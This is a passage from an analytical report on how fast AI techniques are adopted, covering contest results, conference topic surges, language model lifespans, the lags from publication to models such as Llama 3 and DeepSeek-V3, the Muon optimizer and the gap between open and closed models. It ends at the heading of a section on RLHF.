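The older methods did not disappear as quickly. In 2013 the contest added a harder task, detection, in which a system has to locate every object in a picture. The winning team, from Amsterdam, relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results, but a count of teams that used convolutional networks would still include it. Systems built on Fisher vectors, which summarise hand-designed features, also performed strongly every year until 2014.

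### Neural machine translation

Machine translation went through a similar change a few years later, recorded in the results of WMT, an annual translation contest. The older statistical systems combined separately built parts, such as tables of phrases and their likely translations. Neural systems use a single network trained to translate sentences from one language to another.

By 2016 neural systems were winning machine translation competitions. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, described systems that translated in both directions between English and Czech, German, Romanian and Russian. Human judges placed them first or tied for first in seven of the eight directions, among systems trained only on the data that the organisers allowed. A year later Edinburgh tied for first in eleven of the twelve directions it entered, according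 to *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017). Östling and Tang (2017), in *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that another neural system came first for English to Finnish in both the human and the automatic scoring.

These results show when neural systems began to win, but not what share of the entrants used them. A neural system can win when few entrants use one, as happened at ImageNet in 2012. The WMT results therefore suggest that there was convincing evidence for neural systems by 2016, but they show little about how quickly adoption grew afterwards.

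Edinburgh's 2017 system also included three smaller techniques that the team adopted within about two years of their publication. Adam, a procedure for choosing the size of each weight adjustment, was cited to a 2015 paper. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, came from a 2016 paper, and weight tying, which makes different parts of the network share weights, came from a paper published earlier in 2017. All three fitted into a system that the team already had, so they spread much more easily than neural translation itself.

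The components of winning systems are techniques that worked. Östling and Tang tried several other methods with their Helsinki system, got negative results from many of them and left those out of their entries. Measuring adoption lags only from the components of winning systems therefore misses ideas that a team tested promptly and then dropped.

### What 80,814 conference papers show

Contests cover one task each. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers more ground, counting the topics of 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. ACL specialises in language, CVPR in computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning generally. Software extracted candidate phrases from each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied, then ranked them by how closely their meaning matched the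 paper as a whole. The researchers then merged different forms of the same term, such as "LLM" and "large language models".

This method measures what papers are about, which is only roughly the same as adoption. A paper on the failings of language models counts the same as a paper that builds one. The method also misses tools that researchers use but don't highlight. In the late 2010s, many researchers moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, both software libraries for building neural networks, but hardly any would have named the library in a title.

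Khanbayov and Kurban's main claim is that big topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences within one to three years, which they call a phase transition. Their two main examples are diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, and large language models. They contrast these with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and which grew steadily throughout.

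They report counts. The number of papers at the five conferences rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic could grow eightfold without gaining any ground. Dividing each count by that year's total gives the share:

| Topic | Earlier year | 2025 | Growth in count | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 in 2023 (7.8%) | 3,720 (18.8%) | 3.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Diffusion models | 128 in 2022 (1.5%) | 2,101 (10.6%) | 16 times | 7.2 times |
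| Reinforcement learning | 138 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 (6.1%) | 8.7 times | 1.1 times |

Language models also surged as a share of all papers. They were the subject of fewer than 340 papers a year before 2023, and their share was under 3.9% in 2022. By 2025 it was nearly a fifth. Reinforcement learning had about the same share in 2025 as in 2017. Its paper count grew by 31% a year on average while the field grew by 30%, so almost all of what Khanbayov and Kurban describe as steady compounding growth came from the growth of the conferences.

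Diffusion models may already have passed their highest share of papers. Their count rose from 1,696 in 2024 to 2,101 in 2025, but their share fell from 11.8% to 10.6% because the total number of papers rose faster. This may not be the start of a decline, because the mix of conferences also changed. ACL, which probably has few papers on generating images, grew by 65% between the two years, while CVPR grew by 6%. As an invented example, suppose that in both years diffusion models were the topic of 20% of papers at CVPR, 13% at the three general conferences and none at ACL. The overall share would still fall from 11.8% to 11.0%, so the shift towards ACL could account for much of the actual fall.

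The counts also depend on which labels are included. The 3,720 papers on language models include every paper with a keyword containing "language model". The single label "large language models" covers only 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5%. For reinforcement learning, the single label gives about 595 papers, half the figure for the whole family. A change in terminology can also look like a change in research. At ACL, "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, and "large language models" then replaced it. That switch cannot explain the whole surge, because the broad count includes both terms and still rose more than tenfold after 2022.

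### How abrupt the surges were

An ordinary logistic curve looks flat for a long time and then steep, so a surge after years of few papers does not need a special explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban date the rise of diffusion models from a 2020 paper that set out their modern form. The topic accounted for 1.5% of papers in 2022, 6.2% in 2023 and 11.8% in 2024. If the ceiling is roughly 12%, a logistic curve through the 2022 and 2023 figures takes a little over two years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

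Convolutional networks seem to have spread at least as quickly in the ImageNet contest a decade earlier. The comparison is loose, since the ImageNet figure counts entries to a single contest and the later one counts papers at five conferences. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that such rapid adoption is new.

Techniques also spread from one community to another. CVPR had no papers on large language models before 2020. Its papers on vision-language models, which handle images and text together, rose from almost none in 2020 to about 70 in 2025 (2.4% of the conference's papers). At ACL, papers labeled "large language models" rose from 5 (0.3%) in 2022 to 447 (9.8%) in 2025.

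Some of the topics they displaced had only recently been new themselves. Neural machine translation systems were winning contests in 2016, and the topic peaked at ACL in 2019 with 64 papers, or 4.4% of the conference. Its count has been roughly flat since 2022 while ACL has almost tripled in size, so its share of papers has fallen. In computer vision, neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs, peaked at 31 CVPR papers in 2023. A rival method called Gaussian splatting appeared in 2024 and reached about 38 papers the next year. Topics this narrow can come and go within a few years while researchers keep using neural networks, the same benchmarks and much the same idea of success.

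### Predicting the next surge

If surges follow a pattern, it should be possible to spot one early. Khanbayov and Kurban proposed four criteria for a topic that is about to take off:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5 times in one of the two most recent yearly intervals.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the year.

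They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They then checked which topics "exploded", meaning that the number of papers reached at least three times the 2022 count in at least one year from 2023 to 2025.

| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
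| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. In total, 30 topics exploded, so the criteria had a recall of 63%. Random picks would have been right 13.5% of the time, so the criteria doubled the chance of a correct pick. Because the criteria flagged only 71 topics, the 27% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold is a threefold rise in the number of papers on a topic, so it depends on the growth of the field, although they say that a relative threshold avoids this. The five conferences published 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic that kept its share would therefore have reached 2.27 times its old count, and a topic that tripled its count by 2025 had raised its share by only about a third.

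This changes how some of the errors look. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices, was classed as a false alarm because its count peaked at 2.5 times the 2022 level. If that peak came in 2025, its share had grown by a tenth. Offline reinforcement learning, at 1.6 times, is a better example of a topic that faded. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, was one of the misses, though it reached 4.4 times its 2022 count. It failed the first criterion because researchers had been writing about it since before 2020. The criteria can detect new topics but not old ones that revive, as convolutional networks did in 2012.

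Another reason for caution is that Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four criteria after studying five past surges, including those of large language models, diffusion models and Gaussian splatting, which happened mostly or entirely during the test years. The thresholds came from earlier data, but the criteria were based partly on what happened in the test years.

Applied to 2025, the criteria flag 126 topics, and if the past hit rate holds, about 34 of them will triple. Khanbayov and Kurban highlight several, including reasoning (216 papers in 2025, up from 47), retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers (97, up from 22), and systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They expect the surges between 2026 and 2028, so this test is still under way. Since the conferences are still growing, it would be fairer to judge the forecasts by each topic's share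 of papers.

### Whether language models go out of use sooner

The conference data cover nine years and a handful of large surges, which is too little to show whether adoption is getting faster. Trišović tested this more directly by comparing language models released in different years. She found that each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan.

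She scaled each model's yearly use by its own highest year, so that popular and obscure models counted equally, and fitted a parabola to the result. The top of the parabola gives the time to peak, and the points where it crosses half of that height give the lifespan. She then fitted the equation

ln(T) = a + b·(release year)

where T is the time to peak. The slope b was −0.318. Moving the release year forward by one multiplies T by exp(−0.318), or 0.73, which is a cut of 27%.

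She separately fitted curves for whole release years, and these show the same pattern. Models from 2019 peaked at about 4.0 years, and models from 2023 at about 1.5.

The problem is censoring, because Trišović's data stop at the end of 2025 and can't show a 2023 model peaking at age four. She excluded models that were still rising, which removes more slow models from recent years than from earlier ones. Suppose half of all models peak after 1.5 years and half after four, whatever their release year. The 2019 models would average 2.75 years. Only the fast half of the 2023 models could have a confirmed peak, so their average would be 1.5 years. The time to peak would appear to have fallen by 45% even though it had stayed the same.

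Her own figures show why this is a serious worry. The fitted peaks fall at nearly the same point in each group's period of observation:

| Release year | Years observed | Fitted peak (years) | Peak as a fraction of the years observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

Trišović addressed censoring by dropping the most recent models and estimating the trend again. The yearly shortening was 23.5% without the 2023 models and 17.9% without the 2022 and 2023 models. Both estimates remained statistically significant, and she argues that a trend produced by censoring would have fallen towards zero.

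That argument is weaker than it sounds. Dropping recent models still leaves groups with unequal periods of observation, seven years for 2019 and five for 2021. One can work out what the trend would be if every model peaked at the same fraction of its observed years, so that the data contained no real speed-up at all:

| Release years included | Shortening per year, as estimated | Shortening per year from the observation period alone |
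|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 27% | 19% |
| 2019–2022 | 23.5% | 17% |
| 2019–2021 | 18% | 15% |

Like the estimates, the artefact would shrink slowly rather than collapse. The estimate is larger than the artefact in every row, so there may be a real effect, but the gap is only about three percentage points once the two most recent years are excluded.

Another part of the data supports Trišović's view that recent models peaked sooner. If censoring explained most of the difference, many of the 2023 models should still have been rising in 2025, but only one of the 21 was, and 19 had a confirmed peak. The 2019 models peaked at around four years, so a study that stopped tracking them after three would have found most of them still rising.

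How reliable that is depends on the count for 2025, because a 2023 model has only three yearly points and a parabola passes exactly through any three. Suppose that 50, 80 and 90 papers used a model in its first three years. The fitted curve peaks at the last point, and the model counts as still rising. If the database were missing a fifth of the third year's papers, the figures would be 50, 80 and 72, and the same model would have a confirmed peak in its second year. The 2025 count may well have been incomplete in this way, because Trišović took her data from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, as it stood in February 2026. In an earlier study that used a March 2025 copy, she and her colleagues noted that the database lags and that it held fewer papers for 2024 than for 2023.

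Her rule that every model needs three years of observed use skews the results in the same direction, because it selects for quick uptake only among the newest models. A 2023 model had to be used in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to qualify, so the rule excluded any that nobody used until 2024. A 2019 model could still qualify if nobody used it until 2021.

Several of Trišović's other checks supported her finding, though they address other objections. When she varied the threshold that defines lifespan from 30% to 70% of the peak, lifespan still shortened by 22% to 23% a year. When she counted each family of models once, treating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a single case, time to peak shortened by 27% a year and lifespan by 21%. Controlling for model size increased the yearly shortening in time to peak to 30%. A more flexible type of curve put the peaks at almost the same ages. Scientists may also stop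 citing a model once it becomes routine, which would bias the results against her finding by making older models look shorter-lived than they were.

Language models probably do go out of use sooner than they did in 2019, but by less than 27% a year. A later copy of the database would do much to settle the question, since it would fill in 2025 and give the 2023 models a longer record. It would still provide little evidence about techniques, because when a scientist replaces one model with its successor, the new one is usually still a Transformer that learned by predicting text. Every model in the sample was a Transformer, so all of this turnover took place within one design.

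### Scientists who keep using old models

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found little sign that scientists were working with newer and newer models, as they should be if adoption were speeding up everywhere. They studied 522,248 papers that cited any of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be reused for many tasks, including ones in language, vision and biology. As in the later study, they separated papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned it.

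Use across all scientific publications grew from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. The 2024 rate was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science and 0.5% in physics.

In research from 2019 to 2024, the average age of the models used when a paper was published ranged from 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 in physics, and was 4.7 in computer science. The most used model in computer science was ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, with 12% of all uses. VGG16, which came out of the Oxford group's work for the 2014 ImageNet contest, still accounted for 6%.

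Trišović and colleagues also gave average ages for papers published since 2023 alone, and these were higher in ten of the twelve fields. In computer science the average rose from 4.7 years to 4.9, and in engineering from 5.5 to 6.1. The average did not change in biology, and it fell from 4.6 to 4.3 in economics.

The average age of the models scientists use can rise even if new models spread as fast as before, because the stock of available models is getting older. A scientist in 2019 had hardly any ten-year-old foundation models to use, whereas a scientist in 2024 could choose from more than a decade of releases. This bias mirrors censoring, so a rising average age does not by itself show that adoption is slowing down.

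The two studies are compatible because they weight models differently. The study of lifespans counts each model once, so a little-used model matters as much as a famous one. In the study of ages, each use counts equally, so a few models that stay popular for years can dominate the average. If half the papers in a field used a ten-year-old network and the other half always used models from the previous year, the average age would be 5.5 years, even though most models in that field would fall out of use almost as soon as they appeared.

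Something similar seems to be happening in computer science. In papers from 2019 to 2024, the middle half of uses involved models three to six years old. In papers since 2023, that range was two to eight years. Some researchers have moved to newer models while others have kept using old ones, and the average age doesn't show either trend.

Vision models also made up 62% of all uses in the larger study, and language models only 25%. A biologist whose old network already counts cells well in microscope images has less reason to switch every year than someone who studies text. Both studies may be right about their own part of science, in which case AI adoption is accelerating for language models but not for many of the other tools scientists use.

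### Different speeds within one field

Even within one subject, the same technique can reach neighbouring areas years apart. In *Where Does AI Innovation Go?*, Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined 6,839 publications on AI and music from 2015 to April 2026. They sorted each paper by application, such as composing or teaching music, and the technical papers also by method. For three recent families of method (Transformers, diffusion models and foundation models), they measured the time from the first paper using each one anywhere in AI music to the first in each application.

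| Application | Papers | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating music | 1,522 | 0.33 |
| Searching and analysing music | 1,496 | 2.33 |
| Copyright, safety and governance | 163 | 3.33 |
| Education | – | 4.33 |
| Health and therapy | 114 | 5.00 |

The lags exclude the time a method took to reach music, so they are shorter than lags measured from publication. They also end at the first paper, the lowest level of use that could count as adoption. The health figure covers only two of the three methods because no paper on music and health had used a diffusion model by the end of the study. Omitting the third method makes the average lag look shorter than it should.

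Liang and colleagues think new methods go first to areas with large datasets, standard benchmarks and a clear measure of success. Music generation has all three. Health research often needs patients, specialist knowledge and long-term results, which slows adoption however good the method is.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in how many papers each area produces. Health had about ten papers a year over the period, and music generation had about 135. Suppose that 2% of papers in both areas used Transformers from the start. The chance of at least one such paper in a given year would be 93% for music generation and 18% for health, and the first one in health would typically appear in the fourth year. A lag of several years can therefore appear even when researchers in both areas are equally willing to try the method.

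Field size doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Music search and analysis has almost as many papers as music generation, but its average lag was two years longer. Some of that gap may be because diffusion models are made for generating things and have less obvious uses in search.

Liang and colleagues also compared the number of papers using each method in an area with the number expected from the area's total output. Music generation had 90% more papers using Transformers than expected and 132% more using diffusion models. Education, health and governance had fewer papers than expected for all three families of methods. Those shortfalls are better evidence of slow adoption than the lags are, because they don't depend on when one early paper happened to appear.

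## How long published techniques take to reach leading AI models

Conference papers show which techniques researchers study, but not which ones companies use in their best models. Most companies describe their models only in outline, but Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave fuller accounts of Llama 3 (July 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), two large language models that anyone can download.

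Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used those accounts to list 36 techniques for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wanted to know how much computing power researchers had needed to develop each one, and so whether limits on computing power would slow AI progress. He chose the two models because they were the best open models at their release, and also covered their predecessors, LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He included a technique if the developers had implemented it or had cited it as the inspiration for something they implemented.

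Barnett dated each technique but did not work out how long it took to reach the models, so the lags below are new calculations from his dates. For techniques used in Llama 3, the lag ends on 23 July 2024, when Meta published its report and its largest Llama 3 model. For the rest, it ends on 26 December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was released. The median lag is 28 months, and the range is from zero to 10.9 years. The middle half of the lags lie between about 11 months and 4.7 years.

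| Technique | What it does | First public | Model | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a graphics processor separate jobs | Feb 2014 | DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into frequent fragments | Aug 2015 | Llama 3 | 8.9 |
| Transformer | Relates every item in the input to every other | June 2017 | Llama 3 | 7.1 |
| AdamW | Sets the size of each weight adjustment | Nov 2017 | Llama 3 | 6.7 |
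| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | Feb 2021 | Llama 3 | 3.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against the amount of training data | Mar 2022 | Llama 3 | 2.3 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the Transformer's central calculation | May 2022 | Llama 3 | 2.2 |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory while the model writes | May 2023 | Llama 3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Uses only part of the network for each piece of text | Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 |
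| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several pieces of text ahead | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 |

Two of the 36 techniques have a lag of zero because Meta and DeepSeek first described them in the reports that presented the models. Five of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own, and Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation. The median lag rises to 31 months without DeepSeek's five techniques and the scaling laws that Meta worked out for Llama 3.

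Barnett dated grouped-query attention from its May 2023 preprint, which gives a lag of 14 months. Counting from the conference version, published that December, would give about seven months.

### Old ingredients and early adopters

A long lag in the table can reflect a technique's age rather than slow adoption. Once a technique becomes standard, every later model contains it, so the lag to the newest model grows by a year every year. If all developers adopted each new technique exactly one year after publication and never dropped any, a 2024 model with one technique from each year between 2014 and 2023 would have an average lag of 5.5 years.

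Several of the oldest entries in the catalogue have lags of this kind. Byte-pair encoding came from the Edinburgh translation group in 2015. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author says he is no expert on the subject, suggests that everyone was using it before the Transformer appeared. If so, it became standard in less than two years, rather than the nearly nine implied by dating its adoption to Llama 3. The Transformer has a lag of seven years in the table, but OpenAI trained GPT-2, which uses the design, in early 2019.

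The catalogue also shows no sign that developers are quicker to adopt techniques that should not make a model's answers worse. Thirteen of the techniques are of this kind, because they perform mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently. Their median lag is 31 months, against 28 for the other 23. The difference is too small to mean much, and lags to these two models depend heavily on when each technique came out.

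The first leading developer to use a technique therefore took no longer than the lag in the table, and often much less time. The exact time is usually unknown, because that developer may have been a company that describes its models only in outline.

### Four techniques and their lags

Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model uses while generating text. A Transformer relates pieces of text, called tokens, through a calculation called attention, which runs many times in parallel in units called heads. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then combines their values according to how well the keys match. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A model with 64 heads normally stores 64 keys and 64 values per token in every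 layer. If the heads are split into eight groups that each share one key and one value, the model stores only eight of each, which takes an eighth of the memory.

Grouped-query attention developed from multi-query attention, a 2019 technique in which all the heads share one key and one value. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the benefit of multi-query attention was not obvious at first because early tests mostly used small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became important as models grew, and Google's PaLM used the technique in 2022. Sharing a single key and value also made models somewhat less accurate, and grouped-query attention recovered most of that loss. Meta used grouped-query attention in its largest Llama 2 model in July 2023. The lag was two months from the grouped-query preprint to Llama 2, 14 months from the preprint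 to Llama 3, and nearly five years from multi-query attention to Llama 3.

Rotary position embeddings deal with word order. Attention alone would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. The rotary method takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, one pair contributes

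|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the comparison, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows, φ is the angle between them before turning, and θ is the turn per position. The result depends on the distance m − n and not on where in the text the two tokens stand. Tokens at positions 5 and 2 therefore relate in the same way as identical tokens at positions 105 and 102.

Josephson classes rotary embeddings among the techniques that help at any scale, and he and his colleagues found that a set of such techniques improved a model of about 165 million parameters. Researchers can therefore test the method without paying for a large training run. PaLM used it in April 2022, 14 months after the date Barnett gives for the method, whereas multi-query attention took more than two years to reach the same model. This is consistent with techniques spreading sooner when small tests can show their benefits,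 though two cases can't establish that. Rotary embeddings look slower than grouped-query attention in the table only because the grouped-query lag is measured from a late refinement.

Rotary embeddings were also refined later. A September 2023 paper slowed the rotation, which helps a model handle longer texts, and Llama 3 included the change ten months later. Meta already used rotary embeddings in its models, so it only had to change a setting.

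Multi-token prediction had one of the shortest lags in the catalogue for a technique developed outside the company using it. The model learns to predict several tokens beyond the next one, so each passage provides more information for adjusting the weights. This changes the training task and adds some layers for the extra predictions, but leaves most of the Transformer unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 came out eight months after the paper and used DeepSeek's own version, which Barnett lists as a separate innovation. Llama 3 does not use the technique, but its training must have been nearly complete when the paper came out, less than three months before the model's release.

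A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. The one-year lag in the table is for DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's refinement of the idea. Google researchers had published a mixture-of-experts layer for language models in January 2017, almost eight years before DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 does not use mixture-of-experts layers.

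One difficulty with mixture-of-experts models is that the router can overload some experts and neglect others. DeepSeek published a new way of balancing the load in August 2024, four months before it released DeepSeek-V3. That model's version of mixture-of-experts therefore combined several techniques, some of them only months old.

Barnett's catalogue includes only techniques that reached a leading model, so it can't show what share of published techniques do. It also covers only developers who describe their models, and it leaves out post-training techniques such as RLHF. The median of 28 months comes from techniques used in two well-documented models, and a new technique may be much less likely to be adopted than that figure suggests.

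### Muon, a recent case

Muon has a better-documented early history than most techniques. It is an optimizer, a procedure that uses the results of back-propagation to change a network's weights. The usual optimizer for language models has been AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed treating a layer's weights as a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers, and adjusting the whole grid together.

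Muon keeps a running average of the recent adjustments that back-propagation calls for. Any such matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each. Muon replaces all the strengths with roughly one, so that the update becomes approximately UVᵀ. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, the original update would be a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, and Muon would make all three about equal. Finding U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result by repeated matrix multiplication, a method known as Newton–Schulz iteration.

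Jordan and colleagues designed Muon for a network's internal matrices and left the remaining parameters to AdamW. They said that anyone switching from a well-tuned AdamW should need to adjust only Muon's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. That made Muon easy to try, but their own benchmark used a model with just 124 million parameters.

In February 2025, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a paper on using Muon at larger scale. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the resulting model, Moonlight, which had 16 billion parameters and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. In July 2025, less than a year after Jordan and colleagues released Muon, Moonshot reported on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

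This outcome was not obvious. In April 2025 *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, estimated how long Muon's calculations would have taken in training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. For one group of large matrices, they would have taken about 24 seconds per training step, which comes to about nine months over the run's roughly one million steps. The estimate assumed Meta's way of dividing work among processors, and *Dion* noted that a better division was possible in theory.

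*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success to several conditions that happened to suit Muon. Kimi K2 consists mostly of small experts, so most of its matrices were small despite the model's enormous size. Moonshot's way of dividing the model among processors also spread out Muon's calculations, and the software of the time stored the weights in a convenient form that later versions have abandoned. The earlier adoption of mixture-of-experts layers thus made Muon easier to adopt, and a developer of a model like Llama 3 would have had a much harder job.

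Other developers followed in 2026. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI), DeepSeek-V4, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash alongside Kimi K2 as models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says DeepSeek chose Muon for most of the model because the model learned faster and more stably with it, and kept AdamW for parts such as the input and output layers. By September DeepSeek was refining the method by applying Muon separately to each attention head. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this variant and reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had also benefited from it.

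Muon has also spread beyond the large developers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes open language models for Portuguese, reports a trial on about 25 billion tokens before the full training run. Training was steadier with Muon and AdamW together than with AdamW alone, so the team adopted the combination. The PyTorch library now includes Muon, with Moonshot's settings as an option.

The switch from AdamW to Muon is incomplete. *Dion3* argues that Muon needs lower overhead and more flexibility before it can serve as a general replacement. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* finds that Muon usually makes rapid progress early in training and slows down later. Researchers are still comparing the two optimizers, as in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which tests them on models of up to 600 million parameters. The large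 developers known to use Muon are Chinese companies that publish technical reports. An American company could have adopted it earlier without disclosing it, so the time to its first use by any leading developer could be shorter than the documented time.

### Copying a rival's result

Developers also imitate products whose methods have not been published. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish its training recipe. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with openly available weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that several developers followed o1 within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training.

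Those four months are the time a rival took to match a demonstration, since there was no published technique to adopt. They also leave out earlier work by DeepSeek, which had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

A demonstration can help rivals even if it reveals few technical details, because they learn that the problem is worth their effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they talk to one another or change jobs. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.

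Developers can also take a shortcut, often called distillation, by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outputs from R1. The smaller model acquired much of R1's ability without going through the same reinforcement learning, scoring 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 79.8% for R1.

### How far open models trail closed ones

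Epoch AI regularly estimates the gap between the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Its latest overall figure, from May 2026, is four months. The estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. So an open model can count as having caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

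Even six months may underestimate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists larger gaps of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

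These gaps measure how far open models trail closed ones in capability, not how long a technique takes to spread from closed developers to open ones. A model's performance also depends on its data and computing power, and Epoch AI describes many open developers as having about a tenth of the computing power of the leading companies. If a closed developer reveals a new technique in January, and an open developer immediately starts training with it and releases a model in April, the adoption lag is three months. But with less computing power, the open model might only match the best closed model of the previous September, which would make the capability gap seven months.

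The gap can also be shorter than the adoption lag. An open developer might use distillation to match a rival within two months but take two more years to adopt the technique behind the rival's success. Open developers are sometimes the first known users of a technique. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon in 2025, while open models as a group were still behind closed ones.

### How secrecy distorts the lags

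Much less is public about closed models. Barnett had to leave out Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because their leading models are proprietary. Epoch AI's records of 2025 models include training compute estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Companies sometimes delay papers too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

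Of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue, 24 came from Meta's report, but in April 2026 the company released its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a service, without releasing the weights. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. A company can also publish its methods and keep its weights private, or do the reverse, so openness about one is only a rough guide to openness about the other.

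If inventors secretly use a technique before publishing it, the lag measured from publication is too short. Suppose a company starts using a technique in January 2023 and publishes it in January 2024, and a rival reports using it that July. The lag from publication is six months, but the technique had been in use for eighteen. DeepSeek's balancing method may be a mild example. The paper came out only four months before DeepSeek-V3, so the company was probably already testing the method on the model, or using it, by then.

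Lags appear longer than they were when the first adopter doesn't disclose its use of a technique. If a paper appears in January 2023, a closed developer adopts the technique that June, and an open developer becomes the first to report using it in January 2025, the lag appears to be 24 months instead of five. A closed developer might also have invented and used the technique before the paper came out, making the lag negative, as it was for LeNet-5, which banks used before its full description was published. Techniques that companies never publish have no measurable lag, so they don't appear in the averages.

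## How long safety ideas take to reach practice

Safety ideas, which are methods or rules meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, have reached practice at very different speeds. One reached a commercial model within weeks of publication, while another has had more than a decade of research and few clear uses in products. Most of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue make a model cheaper to train or better at its work, so developers have an obvious reason to use them. A safety idea may only add expense, which could slow its adoption.

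Adoption of a safety idea comes in three grades, which can be years apart:

- Studied by others: researchers outside the original team extend or analyse the idea in published work.
- Used: a developer applies it in training or testing a model that it releases.
- Required: a company's policy or a law obliges developers to apply it.

The grades don't have to come in that order. For example, a company that announces a new safety policy requires it from the first day, before anyone outside the company has studied it.

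### RLHF, from video clips to ChatGPT

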